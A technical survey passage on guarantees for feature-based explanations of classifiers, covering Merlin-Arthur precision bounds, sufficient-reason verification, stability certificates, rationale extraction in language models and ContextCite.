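The fish-and-fruit dataset shows that the bound cannot be much stronger. With n kinds of fish and n kinds of fruit, the completeness and soundness errors are both 1/(n + 1), κ is n and α is 1. The bound is then 1/2 − 1/(n + 1), and the true average precision is 1/2. For n = 99, completeness and soundness are both 99%, the bound is 49% and the true average precision is 50%. Someone who assumed that κ was 1 would calculate a bound of 98%.

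The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs. An average precision of 0.929 ensures that the shown features have a precision of at least 75% on about 72% of inputs, but it doesn't show which inputs those are.

Sampling error weakens the result further. Wäldchen and colleagues account for it with Hoeffding's inequality. With 2,000 test inputs from each class, each true error could be up to 3.3 percentage points above the measured one at 95% confidence. This margin lowers the bound in the example from 0.929 to 0.862 when κ is 1, and from 0.776 to 0.550 when κ is 10.

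### Trying to hide discrimination

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether Merlin could conceal a feature that Arthur relies on. They imagined an employer that wants to hire only men without revealing this. They trained the classifier on census records to predict each person's sex from one of 11 columns, including sex itself. They added a penalty of β to Merlin's loss for showing the "sex" column.

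| Weight on soundness (γ) | Penalty (β) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Merlin shows "sex", and completeness is high |
| 0 | 3.5 | Merlin shows "education" for men and "hours per week" for women |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | Merlin shows "sex" despite the penalty, and completeness is high |
| 0.67 | 10 | Merlin hides "sex", and accuracy falls to 45% |

In the second row, the choice of column is a code that Morgana can exploit by showing the other column. When training required soundness, Merlin could not both hide the column and keep the predictions accurate. Because 45% is close to chance, Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that the discrimination stopped. But Arthur can also answer "don't know", so a low share of correct answers doesn't show that the rest were mostly wrong.

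For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary networks to predict sex while keeping the "sex" column's explanation score low, with separate training for each of six post hoc methods, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The networks were about 98% accurate, compared with 75% for a network without access to the column, so they clearly used it. None of the six methods highlighted the column strongly.

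### Two-digit images

The same group of pixels often appears in several small images of handwritten digits, so Wäldchen and colleagues could estimate the precision directly and compare it with the bound. They used two pairs of digits, 2 and 4, and 6 and 9. They found 13 images that shared one set of pixels Merlin chose from a 4, and all 13 were 4s.

The bound was close to the measured precision for large masks but far below it for very small ones. One reason is that with few pixels, Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two digits, and the bound fell sharply because it uses the completeness of the worse class. The bound was also too pessimistic when Merlin was a trained network and Morgana an optimiser, since Morgana could search each test image directly while Merlin had to rely on what it had learned in training.

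Over ten training runs, the bound always stayed below the measured precision. Wäldchen and colleagues take this as evidence for their assumption that κ/α is small. The evidence is weak for small masks, because the gap between the bound and the measured precision is so wide that a much larger κ/α would also fit. The comparison is stricter for large masks, but fewer images share all the shown pixels, so the measured precision is less certain.

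A further experiment with five digits tested whether Morgana was needed. Without Morgana, Arthur made few errors even when the masks were small and their pixels carried little information about the digit. Merlin must have cheated by conveying the rest through its choice of pixels. With Morgana, measured cheating fell to zero and Arthur made more errors on small masks. This suggests that the earlier accuracy had depended on cheating.

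### Can anyone check κ and α?

No one can yet measure κ on realistic data, because its definition covers every possible set of features. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ is at most the number of different features, meaning possible selections, in a single input. In the census experiment, Merlin shows one of 11 columns, so κ is at most 11. This bound is still too high to be useful at 90% soundness, the minimum they required. With perfect completeness and α = 1, the guaranteed precision is 91% if κ is 1 but only 48% if κ is 11. For masks that can select any group of pixels, the bound on κ grows exponentially with the number of pixels in the image.

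A different defence is that a high κ may be hard to exploit. In *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, Wäldchen (2023) considers a Merlin and an Arthur that cooperate to use uninformative features while keeping completeness and soundness high. He proves that finding the best way to do this is NP-hard.

The proof turns a known hard problem, finding the k points in a network with the most links between them, into a problem for Merlin. Each point becomes an input outside the class, and each link becomes two inputs inside it. For each link, Merlin can show either an informative feature or an uninformative one that also appears in the inputs for the link's two end points. Soundness allows Morgana to succeed on at most k of the outside inputs, so to use as many uninformative features as possible, Merlin has to find the k points with the most links between them.

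Under a further conjecture, even a good approximation is hard to find. Wäldchen stresses that this is a worst-case result and does not rule out cheating on real data. Training a classifier is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet it often works. The code would also have to work on test data, which makes cheating harder.

α can fail even when soundness looks perfect. Suppose that images in one class have exactly k nonzero pixels, whose values add up to s. Each has a counterpart in the other class that contains the same k pixels among many others. Merlin shows the k pixels for the first class and any k + 1 nonzero pixels for the second. Arthur checks the sum or counts the pixels, and is always right. The k pixels are uninformative because they appear in both classes. But to exploit this, Morgana would have to find k pixels that add up to s in a crowded image, which is an NP-hard problem.

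Wäldchen and colleagues expect such cases to be rare and recommend giving Morgana an algorithm at least as powerful as Merlin's. They also propose that regulators could require hiring software to have high completeness and soundness. An auditor would run a separate Morgana against the company's Arthur. If the auditor had much less computing power than the company, Arthur could pass the test while accepting uninformative features.

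### Why Arthur has to judge each selection alone

The opponent has a different role in AI safety via debate, where a judge receives arguments from both sides at once. Wäldchen and colleagues show that this can fail when the arguments are features. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers. Class A contains (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and so on, and class B contains (3, 2), (5, 4), (7, 6) and so on. Except for the numbers at the two ends, each number appears once in each class, so on its own it gives no information about the class.

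Merlin always shows the smaller number, and Arthur picks the pair with the largest sum among those containing every number shown. For (3, 4), Merlin shows 3, which also appears in (3, 2), but Arthur picks (3, 4) because it has the larger sum. If Morgana adds 4, only (3, 4) fits. Arthur is always right, whatever Morgana adds. In the Merlin-Arthur design, Morgana could show the 3 from (3, 2), and Arthur would have to classify the pair without Merlin's help.

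Another design sends the shown features to one classifier and the rest of the input to an opponent, which also tries to predict the class. The selector has to leave the opponent nothing that helps it do so. This prevents the boat-and-island code, because the boat would remain visible to the opponent. It doesn't prevent the code in the fish-and-fruit dataset, where the opponent can identify the class only in the two crowded images. A guarantee for this design would therefore also have to account for κ.

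### From pixels to concepts

*Neural Concept Verifier* (NCV; Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to larger image collections by masking concepts instead of pixels. For photographs, NCV uses CLIP to score how well the image matches each of 10,000 short phrases. Merlin and Morgana each show Arthur 32 of these scores, and Arthur makes its prediction from them. For synthetic scenes of simple shapes, NCV uses a different encoder and shows 12 of 64 entries.

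The table compares NCV with a Merlin-Arthur classifier that masks pixels. The last column gives the accuracy of NCV's predictor when it was trained without selectors and received every concept.

| Images | Pixels: completeness | Pixels: soundness | NCV: completeness | NCV: soundness | All concepts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes, 3 classes | 96.6% | 99.99% | 98.9% | 100% | 98.1% |
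| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 15.3% | 96.3% | 83.3% | 99.99% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 35.1% | 99.7% | 67.0% | 99.9% | 77.1% |

Much of NCV's advantage on photographs may come from CLIP, which is a stronger starting point than raw pixels. The pixel version also received only 32 of each image's 1,024 pixels on CIFAR-100 and about 2% on ImageNet. The last column is a better indication of the restriction's effect on accuracy. Showing only 32 concepts reduced accuracy by less than three points on CIFAR-100 and by ten on ImageNet.

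The concepts are easier to read than scattered pixels, but CLIP computes every score from the whole image, so NCV is a form of late masking. If Merlin shows the score for "mug", the background may have influenced that score, and the game provides no way to tell which part of the image Arthur's answer depends on.

The theorems also guarantee little about these results. They cover problems with two classes, so Turan and colleagues apply them to one class at a time against all the others. On CIFAR-100, two random images agree on whether they belong to a given class 98% of the time, so even uninformative features have an average precision of 98%. With a completeness of 83%, the bound for a typical class cannot exceed 83%, so it does not show that the selected features are better than uninformative ones.

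Exact scores are also a problem because two photographs almost never have the same 32 decimal numbers. The numbers can therefore identify the photograph, and with it the class, whatever the concepts mean, so precision is close to 100% for almost any choice of concepts. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate precision reliably for such scores, and they treat the theory as a "theoretical lens" rather than a certificate.

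They also suggest that κ is at most the number of active concepts. But the proof by Wäldchen and colleagues counts every selection Merlin could make from an input. There are about 3.3 trillion ways to choose 12 of 64 entries, so the proven limit is far higher than 12.

### Informative features can still be spurious

Morgana can exploit a feature only if it appears in inputs of the wrong class. If every boat in the dataset is on water and no other picture contains water, Morgana has no water to show, and Arthur can safely accept water as evidence for a boat. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that a feature with high precision on the test data is either informative in the real world or misrepresented in the data. A user can therefore discover a biased dataset from an unexpected feature in an explanation, but only if they recognise it as unexpected.

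The census experiment had the same limit. When Wäldchen and colleagues put back the "relationship" and "marital status" columns, Merlin could avoid showing "sex" and still reach a completeness of 71%, mostly by showing "relationship". The guarantee was met because that column contains values that indicate a person's sex, but whether an employer may use the column is a separate legal and moral question.

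Turan and colleagues tested NCV on the synthetic scenes after adding a deliberate shortcut, such as a colour that accompanied one class in training but not in the test. They compared it with a similar network that used all the concepts and had no opposing selector. When every training image followed the shortcut, NCV was less accurate on the three-class test (94.2%, compared with 95.0%) but more accurate on a seven-class version (92.2%, compared with 90.7%). When about 100 training images broke the pattern, NCV was more accurate on both the three-class test (97.1%, compared with 94.8%) and the seven-class test (94.7%, compared with 92.7%). Such images give Morgana examples in which the shortcut points to the wrong class.

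## Guarantees that hold whatever values the hidden features take

The bound for Merlin and Arthur holds on average over many inputs and depends on two quantities that are hard to measure. Researchers in formal explanation instead try to prove, for one trained network and one input, that the prediction stays the same if certain features keep their values and the others vary freely within a stated range. A set of fixed features with this property is called a sufficient reason or an abductive explanation.

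### Three kinds of sufficient reason

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, use the term more broadly and distinguish three versions. Write f(x_S; z_H) for the class the model predicts when the features in S keep their values from the input x and the hidden features H take their values from z. The versions are:

- **baseline:** f(x_S; z_H) = f(x) for one fixed z, such as a black image;
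- **probabilistic:** f(x_S; z_H) = f(x) with probability at least 1 − δ, when z_H comes from a chosen distribution given x_S;
- **robust:** f(x_S; z_H) = f(x) for every z within a distance ε of x.

In the three-feature example, the model returns x1 if x3 is negative and x2 otherwise. It predicts +1 for the input x1 = +1, x2 = +1, x3 = −1. For each set of visible features, the table shows whether the prediction stays +1 under each of two baselines, how often it stays +1 when the hidden features are randomly set to +1 or −1, and whether it stays +1 for every combination of those hidden values.

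| Features kept | Baseline (−1, −1, −1) | Baseline (−1, −1, +1) | Random values | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | 50% | no |
| x1 | yes | no | 75% | no |
| x2 | no | yes | 75% | no |
| x1 and x2 | yes | yes | 100% | yes |
| x1 and x3 | yes | yes | 100% | yes |
| x2 and x3 | no | no | 50% | no |

Changing the baseline value of x3 changes which single feature is sufficient. In the probabilistic version, x1 or x2 alone is sufficient if δ is 0.25, but a pair is required if δ is 0.1. The robust version always requires a pair.

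A set of features that is sufficient under a baseline can become insufficient when another feature is shown. With the baseline (−1, −1, +1), x2 is sufficient alone but not together with x3, because showing x3 makes the model use x1, whose baseline value is −1. This cannot happen in the robust version, where fixing another feature only reduces the number of inputs to check.

A robust sufficient reason depends heavily on the range ε. Suppose the three-feature model accepts fractional values and returns the sign of the feature it picks. If ε is 0.5, no feature can change sign, so even the empty set is sufficient. Image studies usually use small ranges, so the "hidden" pixels stay close to their original values and the picture remains recognisable. Holding the pixels in a robust sufficient reason fixed then guarantees that small changes to the other pixels will not change the prediction. It does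 not show that the network could recognise the image from the fixed pixels alone.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Bassan, Eliav and Gur study networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They prove that finding a smallest sufficient reason for these networks is NP-complete in the baseline version, Σ₂ᴾ-complete in the robust version and NP^PP-hard in the probabilistic version. Most computer scientists believe that the robust and probabilistic versions are harder than the baseline one.

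These sets are hard to find because an input with n features has 2ⁿ possible sets, and each candidate needs checking. Checking a baseline set takes one run of the network. Checking a robust set requires ruling out counterexamples among infinitely many inputs, which is hard even for a single set. Checking a probabilistic set requires calculating the share of inputs that preserve the prediction.

Approximation is hard too. For the robust version, Bassan, Eliav and Gur show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm always comes within a factor of about √n of the smallest size (28 for an input of 784 pixels). For the baseline and probabilistic versions, the factor is close to n, which is hardly better than returning the whole input. These are worst-case results, so they do not determine how long a heuristic takes on a particular network.

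It is easier to find a set that is subset-minimal, meaning that no feature can be dropped from it. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, describe the usual greedy method, which relies on a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a range:

1. Start with all features fixed.
2. Pick a feature and ask the verifier whether the prediction stays the same if this feature can vary too.
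3. If it does, drop the feature from the set. Otherwise, keep it.
4. Repeat until every feature has had one test.

The order of the tests can change the result. In the three-feature example, testing x1, x2 and x3 in that order gives {x1, x3}, while starting with x3 gives {x1, x2}. Both sets have the same guarantee, regardless of which features the model read.

### How a verifier proves sufficiency

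A simple verifier calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues give an example with the input (0, 1, 1), where the second and third features stay fixed and the first can take any value from 0 to 1. A hidden unit that computes 2x1 + 2x2 + x3 then has a range of 3 to 5. Carrying the ranges through the network gives a score between 46 and 55 for the predicted class and between 15 and 22 for the other class. These ranges do not overlap, so the fixed features are sufficient to guarantee the prediction.

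If the ranges overlap, there may still be no counterexample, because the calculation can combine extreme values that never occur together. Exact verifiers check whether one exists by splitting the problem into cases according to whether each ReLU unit is on or off. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every unit.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues reduce the work by merging units that behave similarly. The smaller network outputs ranges that always contain the original network's scores, so any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, the method splits some of the merged units and tries again. The table compares this approach with the plain greedy method and with SIS and Anchors, neither of which uses a verifier. Anchors samples altered inputs and looks for a set that preserves the prediction on most of them. Each cell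 gives the share of 100 images with a provably sufficient set and the average time per image.

| Method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25%, 0.6 s | 3%, 1.2 s | 17%, 0.1 s |
| SIS | 22%, 323 s | 0%, 554 s | 6%, 95 s |
| Greedy, original network | 100%, 208 s | 100%, 1,838 s | 100%, 23,504 s |
| Greedy, merged units | 100%, 122 s | 100%, 1,181 s | 100%, 10,235 s |

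The test is stricter than the goal of Anchors, which allows some changes to alter the prediction. Even so, the results show that sets which look sufficient in samples often have a counterexample nearby.

### What exact verification can handle

Testing one feature at a time is slow, but dropping several at once is risky. In the three-feature example, either x2 or x3 can vary alone without changing the prediction, but not both together. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding up worst-case effects. For each rival class, the method calculates the lead that the predicted class is sure to have and the most that each feature could reduce it. A group of features can vary together if the sum of their maximum reductions does not exceed the lead over any rival.

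Suppose the budgets for the two rivals are 10 and 20, and letting three features vary uses 2, 7 and 3 of the first budget and 8, 4 and 3 of the second. Letting all three vary would need 12, which exceeds the first budget. The first and third features can vary together, because they use 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second.

Combining this step with an exact verifier reduced the average explanation from 160 to 114 pixels on a small convolutional network for digits, and the time from 57 to 34 seconds. On a fully connected network for traffic signs, the time fell from 56 to 9 seconds but the explanation grew from 313 to 333 features. On a network with two residual blocks for CIFAR-10, the exact verifier ran out of time or memory. A single round using FAME's own bounds proved only about 6 of the 1,024 pixels free to vary. Repeating the calculation, with a limit on how many further pixels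 could vary at once, raised the average to 476, which still left more than half of the image in the explanation, and took about 32 minutes per image. For the full procedure, which adds a final test of single pixels, Boumazouza and colleagues report a lower average of 241.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, address the case in which the verifier runs out of time. The standard method then keeps the feature in the explanation, although it may be irrelevant. Their method, FaVeX, can instead sort features into three groups:

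- invariant features, which the verifier has proved can vary;
- counterfactual features, for which it has found a change that alters the prediction;
- unknown features, for which it has reached no answer.

FaVeX lets the unknown features vary in later tests, which makes counterexamples easier to find. It also reuses earlier work, for example by starting each search from the point where the last one ended. The table gives its results for digits with 784 pixels. The explanations for the two larger networks use the three-way sorting and include the unknown pixels.

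| Network | Nonlinear units | Range ε | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 s |
| fully connected | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 s |
| convolutional, 3 layers | 24,600 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 min |
| convolutional, 7 layers | 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 min |

For the largest network, 249 of the 457 pixels were unknown. The standard method took about four hours per image and found no counterexamples. The averages for this network come from only three images. Both convolutional networks had also been specially trained to be easier to verify, and De Palma and colleagues describe networks of this size as small compared with many real applications.

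Other recent methods give narrower guarantees. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) gives a guarantee against one chosen rival class instead of all of them. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) finds minimal sufficient sets of concepts inside a vision network. Its guarantee requires a linear layer with bounded inputs, and the method has not yet been applied to transformers. Because the concepts come from inside the network, the proof does not identify which pixels were sufficient.

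### A network that outputs its own sufficient reason

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search by training a network to output a sufficient set along with each prediction. They call this sufficient subset training (SST). Each training step works as follows:

1. The network processes the whole input x. One output, h1, gives the class probabilities, and the other, h2, gives a number between 0 and 1 for each feature.
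2. The features with a value of at least 0.5 form the set S.
3. The method keeps the features in S and replaces the rest.
4. The same network processes this masked input and makes a second prediction.
5. Training adjusts the network to reduce the combined loss.

The loss is

prediction loss + λ × faithfulness loss + ξ × size loss

The prediction loss compares the first prediction with the true label. The faithfulness loss compares the second prediction with the class chosen in the first pass, and the size loss is the sum of the values in h2. Bassan, Eliav and Gur set λ to 1 and tuned only ξ.

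How the method replaces the hidden features in step 3 determines which version of sufficiency the network learns. For the baseline version, it uses fixed values, and for the probabilistic version, it draws random ones. For the robust version, it changes the hidden features in small steps within the range ε, looking for values that make the prediction fail.

Unlike a masking module, SST makes its actual prediction from the whole input, so the model can still use the hidden features. The masked pass is only for training and testing the explanation.

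The table compares SST with post hoc methods applied to ordinary networks, using the robust version with ε = 0.12. "Size" is the share of features in the set. "Kept" is the share of test images on which the prediction stayed the same under an attack on the other features. Bassan, Eliav and Gur call this faithfulness, although it measures sufficiency and not whether the network used the features.

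| Method | MNIST size | MNIST kept | CIFAR-10 size | CIFAR-10 kept | ImageNet size | ImageNet kept | ImageNet time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98% | 97.51% | 20.88% | 86.47% | 20.29% | 88.94% | 119 s |
| SIS | 2.35% | 98.08% | 0.87% | 84.64% | 0.15% | 77.32% | 262 s |
| Fong and Vedaldi's search | 40.36% | 97.56% | 60.70% | 92.41% | 78.97% | 90.92% | 267 s |
| SST | 1.42% | 99.28% | 12.99% | 90.43% | 0.46% | 80.88% | about 0.0001 s |

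SST did best on both measures only on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. On the other datasets, it offered a compromise between small sets that failed more often and large sets that failed less. Its clearest advantage is speed, although training takes at least twice as much computation. Accuracy rose by 0.15% on MNIST but fell by 1.96% on CIFAR-10 and 4.7% on ImageNet.

Small sets preserve the prediction so often partly because the other pixels can change only within a narrow range. On MNIST, the sets from Anchors preserved the prediction on 97.51% of images when the other pixels could change by at most 0.12, but on only 16.06% when those pixels were replaced with zeros. SST preserved the prediction on 96.52% of images in the test with zeros, but its sets contained 23.69% of the pixels and its accuracy fell by 1.26%.

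For text, Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained versions of BERT on film reviews (IMDB) and sentence pairs (SNLI), with BERT's mask token as the baseline. On the reviews, SST kept 29% of the words and preserved 98.05% of predictions. SIS kept 23% and preserved 97.89%, but took 15 seconds per review, compared with about a thousandth of a second for SST. On the sentence pairs, SST preserved far more predictions than SIS (95.88% compared with 49.29%) but kept more of the words (39% compared with 13%). Accuracy fell by less than one percent on both datasets.

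The choice of features could also leak the answer. With random replacement values on MNIST, SST kept 0.65% of the pixels, or about five, and preserved 99.11% of predictions. The same network selects the pixels and learns to classify digits from them, so the pixels' positions could encode the digit. Detecting this would require a separate evaluator like EVAL-X.

### Encouraged in training or proved for one input

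SST's training encourages sufficiency but does not prove it for any particular image. The 99.28% on MNIST is an average over test images, and a failed attack does not rule out a counterexample. Sets from Anchors survived attacks on 97.51% of digits in this study, but Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, using a verifier, could prove only 25% of their Anchors sets sufficient. Differences between the networks and ranges may explain part of this gap.

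How a user can check a set for a new input depends on the version:

- In the baseline version, one more run of the network settles the question.
- In the probabilistic version, random samples give an estimate with a known margin of error.
- In the robust version, only a verifier can give a proof.

SST could still reduce the number of verifier calls in the robust version. Testing the set that SST proposes takes only one call, while building a set from scratch takes hundreds. Passing the test would prove that the set is sufficient, but not that it is minimal.

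IBA's zero-bits guarantee also applies to a single input, but it covers only the noise used in that run, while a robust proof covers every value in the range.

### Stability when more features appear

Even if a set of features preserves the prediction, revealing more of the input can change it. In one example, 20 extra pixels changed the prediction from "ladybug" to "adolescent newt". Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, call an explanation incrementally stable with radius r if adding any r or fewer features leaves its prediction unchanged. Under this definition, each hidden feature can take only its original value or zero. Stability is measured against the prediction from the explanation, so a user has to check separately that this prediction matches the one from the full input.

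Their method, multiplicative smoothing (MuS), replaces the classifier h with an average over randomly masked copies of the input:

f(x) = average over s of h(x ⊙ s)

Each entry of the mask s is 1 with probability λ and 0 otherwise. Revealing one more feature can affect only the copies in which s keeps that feature, a share λ of the total. It therefore changes each class probability by at most λ and narrows the lead of the top class over the runner-up by at most 2λ. This gives a certified radius of

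r = (probability of the top class − probability of the runner-up) / 2λ

For example, if the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.05 and λ is 1/8, the radius is 3.2, so adding any three features cannot change the prediction. Since the lead cannot exceed 1, the certificate covers at most four features at λ = 1/8, two at 1/4, one at 1/2 and none above 1/2.

The proof does not require the mask entries to be independent, so Xue and colleagues generate just 64 linked masks and average over all of them, which avoids sampling error. With independent entries, an exact average for 64 patches would require 2⁶⁴ runs.

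A larger radius requires a smaller λ, which hides more of the input and lowers accuracy. ResNet-50 lost the most accuracy, while the image and text transformers lost less. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. It is also conservative, since attacks often failed to change the prediction even when they could alter up to half of the input.

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) leave the classifier unchanged and measure an explanation's stability rate. This is the probability that the prediction stays the same after adding a random set of up to r features to the explanation, with every such set equally likely. In the three-feature example with the baseline (−1, −1, +1), the prediction from {x2} stays the same after adding nothing or x1, but changes after adding x3, so the rate at r = 1 is two-thirds. At r = 2 the rate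 rises to three-quarters, because adding both features restores the full input.

To estimate the rate to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to test

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random additions. An error of ten percentage points at 90% confidence takes 150 runs, however many features the input has. If the prediction survives all of 299 random additions, a user can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the possible additions change it.

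A guarantee that revealing more features rarely changes the prediction is much weaker than a proof that it never does. Jin and colleagues divided images into 196 patches and showed the model 49 of them. There are 529,544 ways to add up to three of the remaining patches, so a failure rate of 1% would still allow about 5,300 additions that change the prediction.

At a large radius such as r = 100, the rate also provides almost no information about adding just a few patches. Almost all possible additions at that radius contain between 55 and 92 patches, because there are far more sets of those sizes.

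In tests on ImageNet photographs, explanations from LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than those from gradient-based methods, and all did better than random selections. The differences were less clear for a language model. Measuring the rate does not reduce accuracy. Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, often raised the rate while largely preserving accuracy. Among the image models, the rate rose most for convolutional networks.

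## Restricting what a language model reads

The features hidden from a language model can be words, sentences or whole documents. A rationale-extraction classifier first selects a rationale, the part of the text that supports its prediction, and then predicts from that part alone.

### Rationale extraction

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a selector and a predictor together on beer reviews. Reviewers had rated each beer's look, smell and palate, and the predictor predicted a rating from the words the selector picked out. If a reviewer gave a beer five stars for its look, a good selection would be a phrase about its ruby colour.

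The selector gives each word a probability, draws a 0 or 1 for it, and passes on only the words with a 1. Training uses score-function gradients to minimise the average of

(prediction − rating)² + λ1 × (words selected) + λ2 × (sum over t of |z_t − z_{t−1}|)

where z_t is the mask value of word t. The last term counts the switches between selected and unselected words. A phrase of six words in the middle of a review has two switches, while six separate words have twelve, so this term favours phrases, as the smoothness penalty of Brinner and Zarrieß does.

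Annotators had marked which sentences in 994 reviews discussed each aspect. The table shows the percentage of selected words that came from the sentences marked for the relevant aspect. Each method selected 13% or 14% of the words for look and 7% for the other two aspects.

| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
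| Selector, each word chosen separately | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Selector, each choice depending on earlier ones | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

Ratings for different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%, so a sentence about smell also helps predict the rating for look. The selector mostly avoided this shortcut. But it read the whole review, so its choice of words could still carry information that the words themselves do not.

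*Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) replaced the 0-or-1 draws with HardKuma masks, which let gradients through. The masks gave lower prediction errors than the original selector on the same kind of beer reviews.

### Training the two parts separately

Joint training can be unstable. On sentences from film reviews, one version of Lei and colleagues' model had F1 scores between 0.49 and 0.83 over five random seeds. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid joint training with a pipeline called FRESH:

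1. Train a first model on whole texts, and score each word using the model's attention weights or gradients.
2. Cut each text down to a fixed length, keeping either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring unbroken passage.
3. Train a new classifier on the shortened texts alone.

With attention scores, the F1 score on the same sentences stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. The table gives average F1 scores for the best version of each method.

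| Task | Text kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues | HardKuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 | – |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

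The comparison may put the jointly trained models at a disadvantage, because their classifiers were tested on selections of different lengths from those they had learned from. These models tended to select all of the text or none of it, so Jain, Pinter and colleagues forced the selections to the fixed length at test time.

### What "faithful by construction" covers

Jain, Pinter and colleagues call FRESH's rationales faithful by construction because the final classifier never receives any other text. This holds no matter how complex the classifier is or how poor the importance scores are. It requires early masking, which removes the words outside the rationale before the classifier processes them.

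The guarantee covers which text the final classifier read. Jain, Pinter and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain why the pipeline selected that text or how the classifier used it. It also does not explain the first model, which read everything.

The selection can therefore still leak the answer. Suppose the first model's highest score usually falls on a full stop in positive reviews and on a comma in negative ones. The final classifier can learn this pattern, and the full stop would count as a faithful rationale. Separate training removes one cause of such patterns, because the selector is not trained to help the final classifier, but they can still arise by accident.

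Jain, Pinter and colleagues also asked people to classify texts from the rationales. For film reviews, people were right 92% of the time with FRESH's rationales, 99% with rationales chosen by annotators and 84% with random excerpts. For questions about a passage, the figures were 69%, 87% and 65%. People can usually tell from a random third of a film review whether the critic liked the film, so high accuracy on film reviews is weak evidence that a rationale is well chosen.

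Hsia and colleagues found similar redundancy in a classifier for the same film reviews. Its confidence in its prediction averaged 85.8% when it received only the 10% of words that an explanation ranked highest, and still averaged 77.7% when it received only the other 90%.

### Teaching a model to expect missing words

Masks can also be learned without changing the transformer. DiffMask (De Cao et al., 2020) trains a small network to predict, from the transformer's hidden states, which tokens the transformer does not need. However, the transformer may not have learned to handle texts with most of their tokens missing.

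In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. They leave half of the texts in each training batch complete. For each of the others, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and replace that share of the tokens, chosen at random, with a mask token.

Training with masks did not reduce performance on complete texts across 16 datasets, although it took roughly twice as many passes. The larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to converge on two synthetic tasks. When every token is hidden, only the length of the text remains, so a sensible model should do about as well as always guessing the most common class. Models trained with masks reached this level, but models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse.

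Madsen and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations on masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. This test often flagged masked texts as out of distribution after ordinary fine-tuning, but rarely after masked fine-tuning, except on a few datasets when every token was masked. The absence of flagged texts does not prove that none were out of distribution.

Because the model had been trained with masking, Madsen and colleagues could use masking to test explanations. They hid an explanation's highest-ranked tokens, recomputed the ranking, hid the next group, and continued until every token was hidden. The explanation's score is the area between the model's performance curve under this masking and its curve under random masking, which is roughly the average gap in percentage points.

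| Explanation | Film-review sentences | Synthetic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Input × gradient, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Hiding one token at a time, size of the effect | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Hiding one token at a time, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |

A signed explanation ranks tokens that support the prediction above those that count against it. Hiding the supporting tokens first leaves the contrary evidence, which can push the model towards the wrong label and make it perform worse than it would with no text. This explains part of the advantage of signed explanations. Beam search did best on both datasets, but it searches for the masking order that maximises this score.

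Unlike ROAR, this test examines the deployed model and needs no retraining. The training masks were also random, so the model could not learn a code from them. However, the test measures how much predictions worsen without certain tokens, which is closer to necessity than to sufficiency. The method also requires a model whose original training included mask tokens, which is not the case for most text generators.

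### Deleting parts of a supplied document

A chatbot that uses a contract or a news article to answer questions produces sentences instead of a class label. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) explains such answers by deleting parts of the document and measuring how likely the model is to still write the same answer. This identifies the sentences that led the model to make a statement, whether or not they support it. If the model misreads a sentence, a search for supporting citations may find nothing, but deleting that sentence makes the mistake less likely.

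ContextCite leaves the language model unchanged and works in four steps:

1. Delete each sentence of the document with probability 1/2.
2. Run the model on the rest and compute the probability p of the original answer.
3. Repeat this with new random deletions.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts ln(p / (1 − p)) from which sentences remain. The weight of each sentence is its score.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for a document of 98 sentences. So few runs can be enough because the fit favours weights of exactly zero, and usually only a few sentences matter for any one statement.

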